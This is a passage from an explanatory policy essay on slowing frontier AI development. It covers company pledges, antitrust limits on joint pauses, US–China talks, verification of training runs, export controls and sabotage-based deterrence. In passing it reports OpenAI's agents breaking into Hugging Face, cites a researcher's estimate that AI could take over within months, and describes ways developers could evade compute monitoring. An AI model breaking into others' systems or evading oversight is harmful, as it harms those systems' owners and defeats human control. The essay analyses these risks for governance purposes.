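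Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay on the same day as Amodei's sequel. Lotz reports that they proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The two companies were asking for similar things, but there is no public sign that either slowed down in response to the other.

### Whose interests a slowdown would serve

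David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping regulation to benefit themselves, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Critics had made the same complaint about the July letter, and The AI Daily Brief adds that the signers were asking Washington to stop work their own industry could in theory stop. Anthropic's June post had also come days after the company filed confidentially to sell shares. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that sceptics saw such warnings as business strategy.

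The proposals' details count against the simplest version of this charge, in which large companies burden small ones. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggested covering only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm even if they follow the rules. A company that wanted protection from regulators and courts would more likely oppose both positions. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports them.

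Large companies could still use the rules against one another. If a law made every company develop at half speed, a company four months behind the leader would need eight months to reach the leader's present position, and the leader could sell the better product for longer. A capability threshold could instead help the company behind, which could catch up while the leader had to wait at the threshold until its safeguards were ready. Amodei's plan includes both kinds of limit, so it is hard to say which company would gain until someone drafts the details.

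Karpf objects to the industry setting its own pace, especially when Amodei's company is winning the race. The November plan partly answers this objection by giving government agencies the power to block models. The objection still applies to Anthropic's voluntary measures, since the company decides which models advance the frontier and when its own delay should end. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan has won little support outside Anthropic.

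Another objection is that China would gain if American companies slowed down. Amodei replies that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can slow China down with tighter export controls. His reply depends on the size of the American lead and how well the controls work.

### The case for stopping altogether

Other critics think the proposals are much too weak. Häggström assumes, generously, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point at which nobody could stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then add up to a delay of 84 days, if research stopped during each wait. If researchers kept working with the older model, and the new one would have doubled their speed, the delay would be only 42 days.

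Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, objected that phrases in the July letter such as "address emerging risks" made a threat to human survival sound like an ordinary engineering problem. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter understated the danger, but thought its ambiguity was worthwhile because fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded one. In November, the safety researcher Paul Christiano went further, calling for a pause until alignment and security are much better. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

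Some critics want companies to stop alone and use the decision to raise awareness. Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Anthropic answers that the least careful developers would catch up. The disagreement is partly about how dangerous a careful company's own work is. Stopping helps even when rivals continue if the company's next model has a good chance of causing a catastrophe. But if most of the danger comes from the rivals, it helps only if they follow or governments react. The experience of 2023 is discouraging, since tens of thousands of people signed a letter asking for a six-month pause and no company paused.

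### What an agreement would need

Companies would have to agree on something they can measure. A cap on training computation is simple, but better methods let a company build a stronger model with the same computation. A limit on the speed of progress is closer to what Amodei wants, but much harder to apply. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. With a range that wide, a company near a limit of twice the earlier pace could plausibly claim to be on either side of it. A waiting period is easier to measure, if everyone agrees which models it covers and when training ends.

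They would also need to check on one another. Anthropic noted in June that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. Even to confirm the 14-day wait, an outside evaluator would need to know when training finished and see records of which experiments used the new model. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis argued that Anthropic had understated how hard it would be to control this technology.

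If a company broke a private agreement to slow down, the obvious response would be for the others to speed up again. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, that threat works only if the others notice cheating quickly, and carrying it out restarts the race. A regulator that could block the cheating company's AI model would be a better deterrent, because the other companies could continue to hold back.

### Competition law

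A private agreement with all these features might be illegal. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US competition law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harms. But they normally condemn agreements to limit output without considering any justification, because such agreements are so likely to harm customers. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

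The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is low because there is no agreement. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failed test still halts another's work. A formal pact carries the greatest risk, and the commitments, checks and penalties that would make it effective would also help a plaintiff prove that it existed.

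Safety might not be an adequate defence even if a court agreed to weigh it. A society of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more sympathetic about AI, because a catastrophe would harm many people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

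Competition law therefore helps explain why companies have not signed a pact, but it does not excuse them for failing to slow down individually, since Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pauses needed nobody's permission. It also makes the state lawmakers' request awkward, because agreeing on the framework they asked for might have exposed the companies to lawsuits.

Felstead prefers a statute that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei's fifth principle would work in much the same way. Without a statute, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance. An earlier Lawfare article suggests they could promise to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research instead of condemning it automatically. The two agencies have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Guidance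 would only partially protect AI companies, because state attorneys general could still sue. Felstead opposes a general exemption for these companies because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

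## The United States and China

Congress could make every American company slow down at once, but it has no power over DeepSeek in Hangzhou or Moonshot AI in Beijing. No court or regulator can bind both the United States and China. Each country will slow down only if its government thinks doing so serves its own interests, and opponents of an American slowdown argue that China's government will never think so.

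### The security dilemma

A country that arms only to protect itself can frighten its neighbours, which arm in response and leave everyone less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that it is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI fits the second condition well, because a model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own systems or break into someone else's.

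In November 2026 Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese officials could make the same argument about American models.

Supply chains cause similar suspicion. The United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries shortly before Trump met Xi that month. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, when asked about the agreement, called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed, exclusive circles. The United States says it is protecting its security, but China sees an attempt to shut it out. Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators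 that further restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, which would reduce American influence over them.

Reassurance can end this kind of spiral if both countries mainly want to be safe, but a country that wants to dominate the other could exploit it. Much of the disagreement about restraint is about whether China mainly wants safety or dominance. American officials and Chinese diplomats each have reasons to present their own country as the defensive one.

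### The argument that China will not stop

In September, Bessent said that if China pulled away from the United States on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026). Amodei also thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

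A calculation with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. In this example, an American success counts as 1, a disaster as 0 and a Chinese success as *v*, a value between 0 and 1. If the United States races, it has a 90% chance of finishing first, and its AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If it slows down, that risk falls to 10%, but its chance of finishing first falls to 70%. China races either way, with a 20% risk of disaster if it wins.

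Racing is then worth 0.72 + 0.08*v* to the United States, and slowing down is worth 0.63 + 0.24*v*. Slowing down is better if *v* is above about 0.56. Someone who thinks a Chinese success would be nearly as bad as a disaster should prefer to race. But if slowing down reduced the American chance of winning by only 5 percentage points, it would be the better choice whatever the value of *v*. So the size of the American lead matters. The calculation assumes that China is pursuing the same goal, and that reaching it first decides the outcome.

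The United States is ahead of China, but not by much. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023* (2026) that the gap had varied between 4 and 14 months. The best Chinese models were still some months behind at the end of 2026. These comparisons use public models, so they miss any unreleased models in either country.

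The American lead in computing power is larger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its data and China about 15%, though the data covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips. A seven-month lead leaves room for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but not for a two-year pause that China doesn't join.

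The evidence on China's goals is mixed. The central government mostly treats AI as a technology to spread through the economy. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and sets no date for building AGI. But a 2017 plan called for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the Communist Party's Politburo said in 2023 that the country should attach importance to developing general AI. The founder of DeepSeek has described AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive has spoken of building superintelligence.

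Chinese officials call for joint rules with the United States. In October 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the two countries should discuss globally applicable standards and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This is weak evidence of restraint, because China is behind and so has an interest in rules that hold back the leader.

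China's chip purchases may be more revealing. Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy with a licence. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would probably want every good chip it could get, but China seems to have prioritised building an industry that does not depend on American suppliers. This supports Rendall and colleagues' judgement that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, although it would also fit a plan to race later, once China has enough chips of its own.

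It is also unclear whether being first gives a lasting advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for just four years, and DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in four months. Theft can also shorten a lead. Before Trump visited Beijing in May, the White House accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). If the accusation is right, faster American development also gives China more to steal.

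Self-improvement is the best reason to expect a lasting advantage. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could amount to what used to be years of progress, and the follower might never catch up. But the same acceleration would leave the leader less time to notice and correct dangerous faults. Hurrying is therefore most likely to cause a disaster in the same scenario where finishing first is worth most.

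### The missile gap

The missile race that Emery-Xu and colleagues use as an example shows how badly a country can misjudge its rival. After Sputnik and Khrushchev's boasts, American intelligence agencies estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, generally made the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap".

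Secrecy on both sides prolonged the error. The Soviet Union hid its weakness. President Eisenhower doubted that a gap existed, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 spy planes, but he could not use them in public without revealing the flights. The flights over Soviet territory ended in May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2. American satellites began to return photographs that August, and by September 1961 the official American estimate was that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 missile launchers, which put the United States ahead.

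The American build-up continued even after better information had corrected the estimate. The Kennedy administration had already sped up its missile programmes, which by then had contractors, budgets and political support. By 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

The disclosure of Soviet weakness also had a downside. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced publicly that the United States was far ahead. Some historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly because his bluff had been exposed. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous.

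China's position in AI differs from the Soviet Union's in 1960 because China really is a close competitor, and anyone can test the models its companies publish. Outsiders know much less about its unreleased models, its total supply of chips and its leaders' intentions. American officials who have to guess at these may find it safer to overestimate China than to risk being blamed for missing a threat.

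In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warn that talk of a race can make patient discussion and cooperation with the other side look foolish, even if nobody is racing. A real race could also lead to open conflict or leave the winner with too much power. They suggest presenting AI instead as a shared problem and a way to address others, such as disease and climate change.

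Something similar happened before the September summit. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If people expect a race, they can take even an offer to talk as a sign of weakness. Gentler language would not remove a real conflict of interest, though. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's alternative also works only if both governments adopt it.

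### The 2026 talks

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. At the first meeting, in Beijing, they endorsed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by the phrase. Liu describes the American account as a list of deals and the Chinese one as a doctrine. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful and thought the meeting had helped bring AI into a more practical framework for talks.

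American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi visited Washington later that month. Both governments then published commitments to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese version, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), adds that the two countries' armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

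The two texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" for AI and the dates differ slightly. The next exchange is due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao referred the question to "the competent authorities", according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

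Neither text defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a prompt warning could help the hospital and convince China that the attack was not deliberate. But a government might hesitate to send a warning because it would also reveal what its country's models could do.

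Another problem is that a channel helps only if people use it, as suggested by the title of an Institute for Security and Technology essay, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

On 10 November, before the meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not promise that either country would slow down. At the September summit, Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

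Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. A fuller Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), reports that Trump listed superintelligence, farm products and energy as areas for closer cooperation. Neither account mentions military AI, the new dialogue or the incident channel. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also rejected global regulation of AI.

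In a television interview the next day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government had put this in writing. AsiaOne quotes three versions of the agreement from the interview, and they differ in scope. The first covers "any military decisions" that AI makes. The second is that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and the third is that no major operation should begin without human involvement. An officer who launched a swarm of drones that then chose their own targets would comply with the third version but not the first.

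*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. China has published nothing that confirms Bessent's account, so it could later deny having agreed or say it agreed to something narrower. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their written accounts.

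Competition continued alongside the diplomacy. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new curbs could test the two countries' fragile détente. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

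### How an agreement could be verified

An agreement to slow down would need much more verification than the dialogue or the incident channel, which don't limit what either country can do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, mutual restraint fails if cheating can go unnoticed for too long. An American president could also hardly ask Congress to trust a Chinese promise that nobody could check.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones. The table gives rough requirements for a 90-day training run. It assumes chips like Nvidia's H100, which each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draw 1.4 kilowatts, including each chip's share of the power for cooling and other equipment.

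| Size of training run | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ operations | 320,000 | 450 megawatts |

The largest of these runs would need as much electricity as a small city, and satellites could probably spot a site built for it. The smallest would fit in an ordinary data centre.

Inspectors could compare manufacturers' sales records with the chips they find in declared data centres, but small errors matter. If a country with 3 million of these chips hid 2% of them, the hidden 60,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 48 days. Counting would also be harder if China made most of its own chips, because inspectors would depend on Chinese factories' records.

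Countries could report their large training runs and let inspectors check the reports, because a chip count does not show what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one method. Chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model's weights during training. The developer later shows inspectors the data, the code and saved copies of the model. Inspectors repeat a few short, randomly chosen stretches of the training and check that the results match the fingerprints. This could reveal a false report without anyone repeating the whole run.

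The method requires chips that record fingerprints reliably and resist tampering. Inspectors would also have to examine the model without stealing it, and neither government is likely to let the other's experts handle its best models. One solution is a secure site where jointly built computers check the model and release only a yes or no answer, but both countries would have to trust those computers.

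*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Combining methods would make evasion harder. The paper concludes that countries could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the necessary tools still have to be built or properly tested. Whistleblowing needs the least new technology, but Chinese employees would take an enormous personal risk by reporting their government's violations to foreigners.

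Better training methods would weaken an agreement between countries to limit computing power, just as they would weaken one between companies. Developers could also evade the limit by spreading training across several sites, or by improving a model by having it work through large numbers of problems, which can look much like serving customers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes monitoring any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, to leave a wide margin. That would make evasion harder, but it would subject many universities and ordinary businesses to international inspection.

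A short waiting period or a limit on the largest training runs would need less intrusive checks than a ban on superintelligence. The two governments could begin by exchanging figures on large data centres and testing the inspection tools on older models, where a leak would do less damage. This trial would show whether the tools worked before either country had to rely on them, though it would not stop a determined cheat.

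### Export controls

The United States can impose export controls without China's consent. It began broadly restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly since. Supporters argue that having less computing power will slow China down, and that a longer American lead gives American companies time to be careful.

China has found ways around the export controls. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. By the calculation above, 140,000 chips like the H100 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad, which is why the November rules cover overseas data centres. Shortages also encourage developers to use chips more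 efficiently, as DeepSeek did with chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the export controls.

The controls may still be useful despite these failures, since China might be closer to the frontier, or ahead, without them. But a longer lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it for safety, and export controls place no limit on American companies. The controls can also make an agreement harder to reach, because China has little reason to accept inspections of its chips if it thinks the results will help the United States find and close its sources of supply.

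The United States could instead offer to relax some controls in return for verified restraint. This would give China chips and the United States information, but it would work only if inspectors could find cheating before the extra chips erased the American lead. Bessent has presented the controls as non-negotiable.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI work at Meta, propose a harsher alternative in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that no major power would let a rival gain overwhelming superiority through AI. A threatened power could spy on the rival's project, sabotage it secretly, attack its computers openly or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every power knows that its rivals can do this, none should try to dominate the others. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,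 or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues take China's security seriously, because they expect China to sabotage an American bid for domination just as the United States would sabotage a Chinese one. They also want countries to make their intentions clear, build data centres away from cities and keep AI chips from terrorists. They suggest inspections could eventually help keep the peace.

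The comparison with nuclear weapons has a crucial weakness. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a government threatening sabotage would have to judge how close a rival was to a breakthrough. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that a country watching chips and data centres could miss an advance in methods or see a threat where none existed.

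As a hypothetical example, suppose a rival has a 5% chance of being close to domination in a given year. Suppose also that intelligence agencies detect 90% of real cases and raise a false alarm in 10% of the others. Only about a third of their alarms would be real. In 1958, American agencies greatly overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would have, even though missiles are much easier to count than ideas.

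Sabotage may also fail to stop a project for long, especially if the rival has copied its models to several places. An attack on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, so a government might doubt that its rival would attack, and continue its project. It might also move its best work underground, where neither inspectors nor spies could easily see it. A defender of MAIM can reply that large AI projects employ thousands of people and are hard to hide, and that governments may resort to sabotage whether or not anyone endorses it. If so, it would be safer for them to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack. To avoid acting on a false alarm, each would need reliable information about the other's chips, data centres and training runs. Inspectors would need the same information to verify an agreement.
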